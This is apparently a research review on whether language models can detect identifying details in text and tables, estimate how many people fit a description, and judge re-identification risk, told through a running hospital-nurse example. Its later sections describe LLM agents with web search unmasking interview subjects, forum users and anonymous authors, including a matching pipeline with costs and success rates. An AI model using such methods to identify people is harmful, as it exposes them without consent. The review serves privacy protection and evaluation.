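*Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could identify which columns of a table contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. The researchers gave it each column's name and ten most common values, the names of the other columns, and the dataset's title and description. They compared it with two tools that don't use this context: Presidio, Microsoft's widely used detector of personal details, and CASSED, a much smaller language model trained for the task.

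| Source of the columns | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI (6,272 columns, mostly synthetic) | 0.793 | 0.996 | 0.766 |
| Kaggle (246) | 0.293 | 0.349 | 0.902 |
| OpenML (258) | 0.684 | 0.501 | 0.964 |
| Hospital records (163) | 0.662 | 0.724 | 0.829 |

The scores are based on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged columns that were personal) with recall (the share of personal columns that the tool flagged). The researchers calculated F1 separately for personal and non-personal columns, then averaged the two. A perfect score is 1.

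CASSED was almost perfect on DeSSI, a synthetic dataset, but it was trained on other columns from the same dataset. It did much worse on other data, and even missed a column called "Email Address". Its high score on DeSSI was therefore a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

GPT-4o did best on datasets from Kaggle and OpenML, two sites where people share data, though it may have seen some of those datasets in training. Its score fell to 0.829 on the hospital records, the only data the researchers were sure was real. They concluded that GPT-4o still missed too much personal data for practical use.

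Context seems to have helped. With the context that one table listed Titanic passengers, GPT-4o classed the "Cabin" column as personal, while CASSED, whose input was little more than values like C123, did not. But GPT-4o classed a column of email addresses as non-personal, perhaps because its heading was a string of random letters.

These scores are weaker evidence about identification than they seem. One of the researchers decided which columns were personal in the three smaller collections, and counted the Titanic passengers' cabins as personal. The GDPR protects only living people, and nobody who sailed on the Titanic is still alive. The same researcher counted hospital patients' marital status as personal, although being married hardly narrows down who a patient is. The labels seem to record whether a column is about people. Whether information relates to a person is only the first question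 in the EDPB's draft procedure, and usually the easier one.

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) study identifiability more directly in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*. They sorted 2,061 columns into those that can't identify anyone, those that might in combination with other columns, and those that identify someone alone. A language model first guessed what type of information a column held, then looked at the rest of the table to decide whether it mattered. For example, an address column in a list of companies may not identify anyone. Checking the rest of the table greatly reduced false alarms, and the method found 94% of the columns it should have, compared with 63% for commercial tools.

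But the model saw only five sample rows of each table. It could recognise the kinds of column that often help to identify people, but it couldn't count how many people in the table shared the same values.

### Details in hospital notes

Ordinary writing has no column headings to show which details could identify someone, and the details that matter most may be the ones that appear least often. In *Beyond De-Identification*, Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) looked for indirect identifiers in 100 real discharge summaries from an American hospital, with the names already removed. They included tattoos, jobs, habits and the way an accident happened, because they were considering readers such as relatives, acquaintances and medical staff. They marked 6,199 phrases.

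They then trained BERT, an older and fairly small type of language model, to find such phrases. Its F1 was 0.85, but nearly nine in ten of the marked phrases were either times, such as "postoperative day number 5", or mentions of departments and staff, and both follow regular patterns. Of the 30 test phrases about the circumstances of an accident or incident, BERT found only about seven. Sweeney used details of this kind to match newspaper stories to hospital records in Washington. An old schoolfriend could also recognize a patient from them, since she is more likely to know that he drove into a dumpster than which day he had his operation.

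The researchers also prompted three general-purpose models to do the same task without training them for it. These models were small by current standards (7 to 14 billion parameters). Their F1 was at most 0.51, they found at most 47% of the phrases, and they often listed phrases that weren't in the text. Baroud and colleagues point out that larger models might do better.

Small models can do well at telling strong identifiers from weak ones. In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), Microsoft's Phi correctly classified about 96% and 95% of the weak indirect identifiers in two case studies, compared with 86% and 87% for manual coding. But classifying a detail is probably easier than noticing it in a page of text.

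### Clues that only work together

A model might be good at spotting single identifying details but miss several weak ones that together identify someone. *QuasiLeak-Bench*, which includes the traveller with diabetes, tests this with 5,000 messages from fictional senders.

The researchers chose the clues before the messages were written so that they could be sure of the right answers. One model read a sender's profile and suggested clues to a fact in it, such as the sender's occupation. A second model kept the clues that were weak alone and found groups of two to four that were revealing together. The first model then wrote a message of about 630 words that contained each clue word for word. It also added a few distractors, which look like clues but reveal nothing true about the sender. The distractors prevent a detector from scoring well by flagging whatever sounds personal.

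The detector, which can be any model or tool, gets the message, the sender's profile and a list of the attributes the sender wants to hide. It has to quote all the clues to each hidden attribute and name the attribute. Suppose a group contains g clues, and the detector returns r phrases, m of which are clues from that group. If it names the right attribute, it earns this many points:

(m/g)² × (m/r)

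A model that finds two of three clues and nothing else earns 4/9 of a point, while one that finds all three plus one irrelevant phrase earns 3/4. The scoring therefore penalizes a missed clue more than an irrelevant phrase, which makes sense if missed identifications usually do more harm than false alarms.

The final score is again a type of F1, this time out of 100. It is twice the total points, divided by the number of groups the detector reported plus the number it should have reported. Flagging something the sender was happy to share counts as two mistakes.

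| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the best prompted model | 75.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B, the best prompted model that runs on a user's own machine | 24.2 |
| The best existing privacy detector | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 3,500 of the messages | 79.8 |

The prompted models saw three solved examples first. Without these examples, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.7. The trained model's score comes from 1,000 messages it had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same messages.

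Existing detectors did badly because these messages reveal things only indirectly, and most detectors don't look for indirect clues. Presidio, which searches mainly for explicit details such as names and phone numbers, scored 0.0. A hospital that ran the nurse's summary through such a filter would learn very little if the filter found nothing.

The small models mostly missed the clues. Of the 17 set-ups that could run on a user's own machine, 14 left more than three quarters of the groups untouched. This matters because someone who sends a private message to an AI company for checking has already shared it with that company.

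Large models were also poor at noticing some kinds of clues. The five commercial models earned an average of 76.5% of the available points for clues to education, but 33.9% for clues to income.

Qwen3.5-4B has only 4 billion parameters, so its result suggests that a small model can learn this task. But the researchers produced its training messages in the same way as the test messages. They also tested it on 20 real documents, all speeches in Congress or arguments before the US Supreme Court. It found at least part of the marked group in 9 to 12 of them, depending on the training run. The untrained version found nothing, so the training helped on real writing, but four large commercial models still did better, finding at least part of the group in 17 to 19 documents.

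Even those 20 documents are a narrow test. The researchers searched 700 real documents to find them, and every usable group revealed the speaker's occupation. In one, it was easy to guess that the speaker was a legislator, because the clues were "Thank you, Senator Reid", "I rise today" and a mention of the Senate's opening prayer.

The more serious limit is that all the clues in the benchmark point to private attributes, and none to who the sender is.

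### How people did on the same task

To test whether a human reviewer would catch what a model misses, four of the researchers behind *QuasiLeak-Bench* each read 50 messages from a separate sample of 200. They first answered on their own, then saw the answers of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, and could revise theirs.

The reviewers scored 23.0 on their own and 53.7 with help from Claude Opus 5, which scored 60.1 by itself on the same messages. They would have scored higher by accepting its answers unchanged. The model found 94 of the 126 groups at least in part. The reviewers dropped 14 of those and found only 2 of the 32 it missed.

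These reviewers were privacy and language researchers who knew how the messages were made, so ordinary readers would probably do worse. But the scoring may be unfair to people, because a reader who realises that the traveller has diabetes but quotes only two of the three clues gets less than half a point.

There is also some circularity in the test. A language model decided which groups of clues were revealing, so if some are revealing only to language models, the test counts those as human failures. The researchers checked for this by showing reviewers 795 groups with the clues already marked. Both reviewers agreed that the clues together supported the attribute in 77% of cases, and both rejected the claim in only 5%. (They could change their answers after seeing what several models had decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.)

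People usually see how clues identify someone when the clues are pointed out, but rarely notice this in a page of text. This is a reason for an agent to show a reviewer the specific details it thinks could identify someone, and not just ask whether a document looks safe. Showing these details doesn't help with any the agent has missed.

### Everyone in the document

A document can also identify people other than the one it is mainly about. The nurse's summary says her ward moved her to night shifts without asking her, which is a criticism of whoever runs the ward. An agent that thinks only about the nurse might remove her details and leave the ward's name in.

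*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SPIA that scores every person in a document. It contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts, which together mention 1,712 people. A model first lists everyone in a document, then infers up to 15 kinds of fact about each person, such as name, age, job and nationality.

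Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% of the people that human annotators had listed, and 91% of the facts it inferred about them were correct, so a model that looks for everyone in a document can evidently find most of them.

The researchers then anonymised the documents in several ways and had Claude infer the facts again. Their main measure, the protection rate, is the share of facts Claude could no longer infer. Suppose Claude could infer six facts about a nurse and two about her manager from the original document. If it can still infer three about the nurse and both about the manager, three of the eight facts are protected, so the protection rate is 37.5%. A second measure gives each person equal weight. The nurse's rate is 50% and the manager's is 0%, so the average is 25%, which shows more clearly that the anonymiser failed to protect the manager.

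One of the anonymisers, a model trained to mask identifying phrases in court judgments, hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers in the judgments, but its protection rate was only 33%. Google's Gemma 3, instructed to paraphrase the text, had the highest protection rate on the judgments, at 68%, but its paraphrases scored lowest for staying readable and close to the original. GPT-4.1, instructed to redact a list of categories, reached 67%.

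Another method repeatedly uses a language model to attack a text's anonymity and removes whatever gave the main person away. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the facts about the main person, who had brought the case, but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the judgment. The second figure includes the main person, so the rate for the others was probably slightly lower.

The pattern reversed on the online posts because the people in them are more closely connected. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides a fact about the author and also removes Lisa.

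A protection rate of 33% doesn't mean that a reader could identify two thirds of the people. Oh and colleagues give every fact the same weight, so a witness's sex counts as much as a passport number. They also count anyone the text mentions individually, whether or not a reader could find out who that person is. A judgment that still reveals that a witness was a male police officer scores badly, even if thousands of officers fit the description. The results are good evidence that hiding names and numbers leaves many clues behind, but not that those clues are enough to identify anyone. (For that, a model would also have to estimate how many people fit them.)

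### Identifiable, or just private?

An agent that notices a detail still has to recognise it as identifying and not merely as sensitive.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 13 language models and 677 people from 45 countries to rate how private texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). They used 250 texts, including work emails, medical questions, restaurant reviews and posts from mental health forums. Each person rated 20 texts, and each text got about 55 human ratings.

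They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.39 among all the people and averaged 0.54 for pairs of people. The commercial models agreed with one another much more (0.84), but the two smallest models hardly agreed (0.13).

Most of the larger models came close to the average human rating of each text, but they agreed with individual people only about as well as those people agreed with each other. One would expect this even from a very good model, since no single rating can match people who disagree.

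The researchers say that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, with an average rating of 2.6 against 2.4. But the smallest models account for much of the difference. One model with a billion parameters averaged 3.6, while all three OpenAI models averaged 2.2, below the human average. An agent built on a small model might therefore raise many false alarms, but the study doesn't show that large models are generally overcautious.

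It also can't show whether models distinguish identifiability from sensitivity, because the rating scale combines them. A text gets a 5 if it contains "highly sensitive information, such as direct personal identifiers". The scale therefore has no good rating for an intimate confession by an untraceable person, or for a dull email containing its sender's full name and phone number.

The models' written explanations usually mentioned both the identifying details and how sensitive the content was, so the models could at least consider both. But their ratings suggest that the subject matter strongly influenced their judgments. On average, models rated posts from a mental health forum 3.8 and emails from the energy company Enron 2.6, while people rated them 3.2 and 2.5. Work emails often contain many names, and people on health forums often use pseudonyms, so the emails might well have been rated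 higher if the ratings had measured identifiability alone.

An agent should therefore ask a model separately who could recognise the person and how much harm that would do, rather than rely on a single privacy score. This study didn't test whether models answer the two questions consistently.

### Can human judgement serve as the yardstick?

Large models seem fairly good at noticing identifying details when told to look for them. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the planted clues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly everyone in a document. The results are much worse for small models and standard filters, which an organisation would use to keep its data in-house. None of these studies tested a leading model on the rare, odd details in real hospital notes, where evidence matters most.

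All of this depends on labels that people made or checked. Part of the disagreement behind the agreement score of 0.39 comes from the question that Meisenbacher and colleagues asked, so the score is a weaker reason to distrust the labels than it may seem. One participant chose "harmless" whenever the writer was unidentifiable, "no matter what kind of information the text contained", while others went mainly by the topic. People using these two approaches could agree on every fact about a post and still rate it 1 and 5.

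People agree much more when the question is factual. The annotators who worked for Oh and colleagues listed the same people about 95% of the time, and their facts about those people matched in over 90% of comparisons. (These are plain percentages, so they aren't directly comparable with alpha.)

Agreement falls again when annotators have to judge what a detail reveals. The two annotators of the hospital notes had an overall F1 agreement of 0.87, but only 0.41 for phrases that indirectly describe an identifier, such as "lives in a halfway house", which reveals something about the patient's address. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, pairs of reviewers disagreed in about a third of the documents on whether all the groups of clues were revealing enough. Human labels are therefore good for checking whether a model has found a person or a stated fact, but less reliable for checking whether the facts it found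 are enough to identify someone.

Asking more people wouldn't solve this. Averaging 55 ratings smooths out individual quirks, but whether a text identifies someone doesn't depend on the average reader. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an average-reader test in the case of the anti-fraud office's press release. The people who rated the forum posts almost certainly didn't know the authors. An author's sister might have recognised her from one sentence that all 55 raters thought harmless, and a model that matched their average would also have rated that sentence harmless.

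A better test is whether someone who might read the text can tell who it is about, as when Thelma Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers. None of these studies checked this. Researchers could do so with the nurse's summary. With her consent, they could show it to people on her ward, ask who wrote the letter and which words they recognized her by, and then see whether a model had flagged the same words.

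## Whether models can estimate how many people fit a description

Once an agent finds the nurse's speciality and recent leave in her summary, it has to estimate how many people fit both. It probably can't look this up, because hospitals don't publish how many of their paediatric nurses have just come back from leave. But it can break the estimate into parts that are easier to guess, such as the share of hospital staff who are nurses.

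Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, developed BRANCH, a method that makes a language model systematically estimate how many people in the world fit a description. They call this number k, after k-anonymity. They designed BRANCH for people who post under a pseudonym on sites like Reddit and want to know how many people match what they have written.

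### From a text to a number

BRANCH has six steps:

1. The model selects the details that it could plausibly find statistics for, such as a job or a town.
2. It puts them in an order that makes them easier to estimate. Statistics on the share of tech workers who are women are easier to find than statistics on the share of women who work in tech, so the job comes before the sex.
3. For each detail, it decides which of the earlier details make a difference.
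4. It turns each detail into a question about a population, such as what percentage of tech workers in a certain town are mothers. It splits some of the harder questions into parts.
5. It answers the questions from what it learned in training. If it has little confidence in an answer, it simplifies the question and tries again.
6. An ordinary program multiplies the answers, starting from the size of the broadest group.

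The nurse's summary is on the hospital's own website, so the broadest group is the hospital's 900 staff. Suppose that 30% of them are nurses, that 10% of the nurses are paediatric nurses, and that 4% of all staff have recently come back from parental leave. (These percentages are invented.) Then the number of people who fit is

900 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.04 ≈ 1

But the 4% is an average that includes surgeons close to retirement. If paediatric nurses are mostly in their thirties, perhaps 12% of them have just come back from leave, and the answer is

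900 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 3

The third step is meant to catch this. The agent should ask how many paediatric nurses have been on leave, not how many staff have.

In this example, ignoring the dependence makes the group look too small, which could cause a false alarm. Ignoring it can also make a group look too large. The same figures give 27 paediatric nurses. If 30% of all staff are men, an agent that ignored the dependence between sex and job would estimate that about eight of the 27 are men. But if only 4% of paediatric nurses are men, there is probably just one, and a summary that mentions "a male paediatric nurse" identifies him.

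Multiplication also has a problem when groups are small, because it gives the number of people we would expect to fit if we didn't already know that somebody does. We know that one paediatric nurse fits, because she wrote the letter, so we need to estimate how many of the other 26 do. At 4%, we would expect one more, for a total of two, and there is a 35% chance that she is the only one. At 12%, we would expect three more, and that chance falls to about 4%. For a group of thousands, the extra person makes little difference.

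### How accurate the estimates are

Zheng and colleagues collected 220 documents: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones and 40 real conversations with chatbots. Each document contained about four personal details on average.

Nobody knows how many people fit the description in a Reddit post, so human annotators worked out reference values. They decided which details depended on which, looked up statistics online and multiplied them. To check this method, they used it to estimate the sizes of 100 groups whose sizes were on record, such as the government workers in a city, without looking at those records. Their average error was 22%, about as large as the census's margin of error for these groups.

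That is a good result for groups defined by ordinary demographics, but less reassuring for posts with details that no census counts, such as two knee injuries. The annotators also followed much the same steps as BRANCH, so the test wouldn't reveal a flaw in those steps.

An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of five of the reference value. If the reference value was 500, for example, anything from 100 to 2,500 was correct. The researchers compared BRANCH with ordinary step-by-step prompting, in which the model reasons its way to an answer without a fixed method. The best model was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025:

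| Estimator | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, step-by-step prompting | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| o3-mini with BRANCH | 40% | 73% | 81% |
| Second human annotator | 51% | 79% | 86% |

The last row compares two annotators on a tenth of the documents. Their estimates differed by more than a factor of two almost half the time, so BRANCH comes fairly close to human performance partly because people also find the task hard.

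BRANCH helped most with complicated documents. When a document had four or more personal details, o3-mini was correct 74% of the time with BRANCH and 55% without it.

About a quarter of the errors with step-by-step prompting came from treating related details as independent. For a post by someone with autism and social anxiety, the model used 10% as the share of people with social anxiety, although the share among autistic people is about 50%. Another fifth of the errors came from not splitting up hard questions, and 15% came from not recognising that a detail was unique. When a post named a business called "Townsbridge InfoTech", the model assumed that one person in 10,000 used that name and estimated that 250 people fit the description, when only one did. The other errors came from choosing the wrong details or getting the percentages wrong.

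Dependence between details matters more in some texts than in others. When GPT-4o had to treat all details as independent, its success rate with BRANCH fell from 67% to 48% on the Reddit posts but stayed at 67% on the chatbot conversations.

Looking up the statistics online hardly helped. The best search system raised GPT-4o's overall success from 67.0% to 67.4%, because BRANCH's questions are so specific that for 71% of them the first ten search results contained no evidence. Search results could also mislead the model. It got the share of students in their second year wrong after reading that one university had a 90% "first-year retention rate".

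These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers gave them a correct list of the personal details in each document. When GPT-4o had to find the details itself, as the hospital's agent would, its success rate with step-by-step prompting fell to about 50%.

### What an error of a factor of five costs

Suppose two people fit a text and a model estimates ten. The test counts this as correct. But someone guessing between the two candidates would be right half the time, while the estimate implies one time in ten. If the agent's rule was to publish whenever at least five people fit, the number Harvard and MIT chose for their student records, it would publish the text. An estimate of one would also be wrong, but it would do little harm, since the agent should hold the text back either way.

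If 10,000 people fit the description, any estimate from 2,000 to 50,000 passes the test. Even with 2,000 candidates, a guess at who the person is would almost certainly be wrong, so the agent would make the same decision for any estimate in this range. The error would matter only if the reader knew something else about the person. For example, if that extra fact fits one person in 1,000, an estimate of 2,000 leaves two candidates and an estimate of 50,000 leaves 50.

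The 73% figure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so it doesn't show how often an agent would publish something it should have held back, which depends on the overestimates. With BRANCH, o3-mini's estimates were more than five times too high in 12% of cases, compared with 24% for step-by-step prompting, which in one case estimated 2.5 million people when the reference value was one. Less than 4% of all BRANCH's estimates were both this far too high and for a group of fewer than ten people, so the error rate among texts that fit fewer than ten people, like the nurse's summary, must be higher.

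An agent can reduce the danger by estimating several times and comparing the answers. The researchers ran GPT-4o with BRANCH five times on each Reddit post in the test set and averaged the answers. The average was correct for 86% of posts when the five answers were similar, but for only 49% when they varied a lot. The answers also varied widely in most of the serious errors on small groups, so an agent could pass those cases to a person.

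### Newer tests

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. Those models would probably do better, particularly at recognising that a company name is unique. A few newer studies test related skills.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics, many of them about groups defined by several characteristics. One was the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The models' estimates were typically about as accurate as the average of five random members of the group. This is only indirect evidence, because the models estimated averages, not group sizes. None of the models tested was newer than spring 2025.

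The models also had to give uncertainty estimates, which were a good guide to their accuracy on health statistics, but not on salaries or company finances. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) similarly found that models give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate orders of magnitude. An agent should therefore probably rely more on the spread of repeated answers than on a model's stated confidence.

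Similar estimates can still be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tend to get the same questions wrong, which limits how much averaging their estimates can help. If five estimates for the nurse's summary share the same wrong assumption about how many nurses take leave, their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. The study's instructions to models also list a dropped or extra factor of ten as the most common failure and tell them to use a calculator for the multiplication, as BRANCH does.

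### Using estimates to rewrite requests

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) used estimates of k to protect the privacy of people who ask chatbots for help. In their set-up, a small model on the user's device removes private details from a request and sends the result to a stronger model run by a company. The small model then uses the reply to answer the original request. For example, it might change a request for a biography of a 35-year-old nurse in Boston to a request for a biography of a nurse.

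The researchers automatically tuned the small model's instructions, rewarding both good answers and rewritten requests that fit many people. They estimated that number, k, with a simplified version of BRANCH run by GPT-5-mini. They used the estimates only to score requests during tuning and testing, so the system doesn't check k each time somebody sends a request.

They tuned the instructions on 166 real requests and tested them on a separate set. Their k score is logarithmic. It runs from 0 for one person to 100 for 400 million people, the researchers' figure for the number of English speakers, and a score of 50 means 20,000 people. The table shows the results before and after tuning:

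| Model on the user's device | Answer quality | Direct identifiers leaked | k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 → 48 | 44 → 33 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 → 67 | 29 → 11 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 83 | 25 → 36 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 27 → 46 | 55 → 62 | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 → 65 | 54 → 63 | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83 → 80 | 35 → 67 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

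Answers improved for five of the six models, but four of them leaked more direct identifiers than before, which the tuning didn't penalise. The k scores hardly moved, and fell for three models, but even small changes can matter on this scale. The fall for Qwen-2.5-7B means the typical group shrank by more than half.

Li and colleagues suggest that the scores were so high and steady because many rewritten requests contained nothing the estimator could use, in which case it defaulted to the full 400 million people. This may be fine for a request with no personal details left, but it is dangerous when a detail is hard to count, because the estimator then rates the request as safe only because it couldn't tell how many people the detail fits. HHS describes an expert who does the opposite. She doesn't know how many 25-year-old men live in a region, so she assumes that the one in the data is the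 only one. There are really five, so her assumption causes a false alarm, but it can't cause a missed identification.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't calibrated their estimates against real population statistics. They think treating details as independent makes k too low, which would be the safer error. It does so for the nurse's leave but not for the male paediatric nurse. The study is therefore weak evidence that aiming for a higher k protects anyone.

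### Why k doesn't settle the legal question

Even a perfect estimate of k, the number of people who fit a description, would not show whether a text legally identifies someone, because the legal tests depend on what readers could realistically do. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), which tests whether models obey limits on how much detail to reveal, also distinguishes narrowing down the candidates from the real-world risk of identification. It describes measuring that risk as a separate research problem.

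A person may be impossible to identify even if they are the only one who fits a description. HHS explains that putting a name to a unique record also requires a source that contains names and a way to link the two. The exact number of minutes between a patient's doses of medicine may be unique in a hospital, but very few people have access to a named record of it. The same k can also carry a different risk in different places. HHS notes that the voter list was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

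Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that a k of one means that someone who knows the writer and all the details, such as a close friend, could identify the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

A colleague, on the other hand, can sometimes identify one person in a group of fifty. Suppose the hospital's summary says only that a nurse objected to being moved to night shifts, and fifty nurses have recently been moved. A stranger can't tell which of them objected, but a colleague who heard her arguing with the ward manager about it can. The EDPB lists colleagues, friends and neighbours among the people whose knowledge may count. No population statistic covers the argument with the manager, so BRANCH would probably leave it out of its estimate.

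An agent could instead estimate how many candidates remain for each kind of reader, and Zheng and colleagues suggest developing estimates for readers such as a co-worker. The agent would also have to report the result clearly. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who receive such estimates before posting. One participant took a k of 20 to mean a one-in-20 chance of being identified, and thought the character would be relieved. The hospital's manager could make the same mistake if the agent reported only that k was 3. The report would be clearer if it said that about three nurses fit the summary and that people on the ward will probably know which one complained.

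## Whether models can judge what an outsider could find out

An agent that knows how many nurses fit the summary still has to judge what a reader could find out about them. Researchers have hardly tested whether models can do this. They have mostly had models try to find people from a text, which shows that the text identifies someone if the search succeeds.

### From interviews and accounts to names

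In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted interviews in which its AI asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether ordinary language models with web search could identify the scientists. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist discussed published work. A model searched for publications that fit each description and rated its confidence in every match. It gave very high confidence ratings to matches for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of those matches after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand.

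Research projects are good quasi-identifiers because few teams do the same work. A matched paper often has several authors, so the match doesn't always identify who gave the interview. Some of the matches were theses, though, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Li had no list of participants, so nobody confirmed the six matches. When Li reported them, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw interviews and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

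Lermen and colleagues searched for 33 of the same scientists. Their agent named eleven, and they judged nine of the names correct, again without a list to check against. To test on people whose identities they could confirm, they then took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other unique identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. It named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong one for 25, and it nearly always declined to answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

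People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so the researchers warn that 67% may be too high for other accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even if it does, each name the agent gives would be less reliable for people who hide better. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of these users. If it also named the wrong person for 7% of more careful users, but correctly identified only 10% of them, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong.

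An agent that searches the web for one person at a time is too slow to compare thousands of accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also built a faster system. A language model extracts facts from each account's posts, and the system converts those facts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare quickly. A model then examines the closest candidates in detail and rates its confidence, so the system can drop doubtful matches.

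When the system linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it found 45.1% of the true matches with 99% of its answers correct. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the detailed examination, without which the system found only 4.4%. In its best setting, it found 68% of matches with 90% of its answers correct. It did much worse at recognising the same Reddit user in different film communities, where it found 2.8% of matches with 99% of its answers correct. In most of these tests, every account had a match among the candidates, which a real searcher can't assume.

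### What web search adds

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created interviews for which they knew each subject's identity. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for answering strangers' questions and collected facts from web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview for each person, in the style of Anthropic's interviews, that hinted at who they were without naming them. People who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

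The researchers tested 15 set-ups, each a model with particular settings, and told the models to identify the subject of each interview. The best five succeeded for 47–48% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Wen and Li tested four models both with and without search, and search helped all four identify the subjects. Without it, three of the four still identified 15–28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Cutting off an agent's web access therefore doesn't stop it from recognising people.

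Agents that could search struggled mainly to find the right page. Once the subject's name appeared in a search result, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even the most successful searcher got the name to appear for only 53% of the interviews. This makes identifiability hard to judge from the interview alone, because two equally detailed interviews can carry different risks if a search engine returns one person's staff page and not the other's.

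Everyone in this test had a public web page, so the results don't show how often agents could identify people in general. When Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Without a list of participants, they couldn't tell how many others were identifiable.

### Recognising an author from one text

A text can identify its author even if it contains no facts about them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, list of candidates or writing samples.

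The researchers' best evidence comes from 15,136 peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the names of the 3,342 reviewers had never been public. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference, and he carried out this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the weakest model tested did so for 5%.

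The models seem to use both what people write about and how they write. In a small test on 34 new research papers, researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about a paper and asked for two people who work on that topic. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model read the whole paper and had to say who wrote it, it named an author for 76%.

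Success at identifying a writer depends heavily on how much that person has already published. The researchers also tested the models on Reddit comments written after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but for only 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. It named every fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but named the writer for only 4% of stories by people with no profile on the site.

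The agent would therefore put a nurse who writes a popular blog at risk of this kind of recognition if it quoted a few paragraphs of her letter, even ones about hospital policy in general. The risk is fairly low for a nurse who has published nothing.

### What people don't know about their own exposure

A study by Paleka and colleagues suggests that people are unreliable judges of what outsiders could learn about them. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, an agent investigated about 140 volunteers, and the 89 who read and assessed the dossiers it wrote about them rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Four in five found at least one thing that shocked them.

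One volunteer hadn't expected the agent to link them to their father, because neither of them had mentioned the relationship publicly. Another had thought an affair was well hidden, but the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. The agent also guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites and worked out people's time zones from the timestamps on their programming work.

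The volunteers could check the facts against their own lives, so the accuracy ratings are better evidence than an unconfirmed match. The agents already knew whom they were investigating, but the study still shows that people can know every fact about themselves and not foresee which ones an outsider could piece together. The nurse might approve a summary that a determined reader could trace to her. An agent judging it for her would have to think of methods she has never heard of.

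### Are attacks on redacted text overrated?

Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, argue that researchers have greatly overestimated how well language models can undo redaction. They reviewed attacks published between 2022 and 2025 and found that the attacker often already had the answer:

- Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus had GPT-4 name people in redacted Swiss court rulings. It succeeded in five of seven cases, but it had news articles that gave the names.
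- Patsakis and Lykousas had GPT-3 recognise celebrities from redacted biographies. It recognised 59% of them, but its training data had included their Wikipedia pages.
- Lukas and colleagues had models fill in masked names in court judgments and other documents. Models trained on the original documents guessed up to 18% of the names in one collection, while models trained on the redacted versions guessed none.

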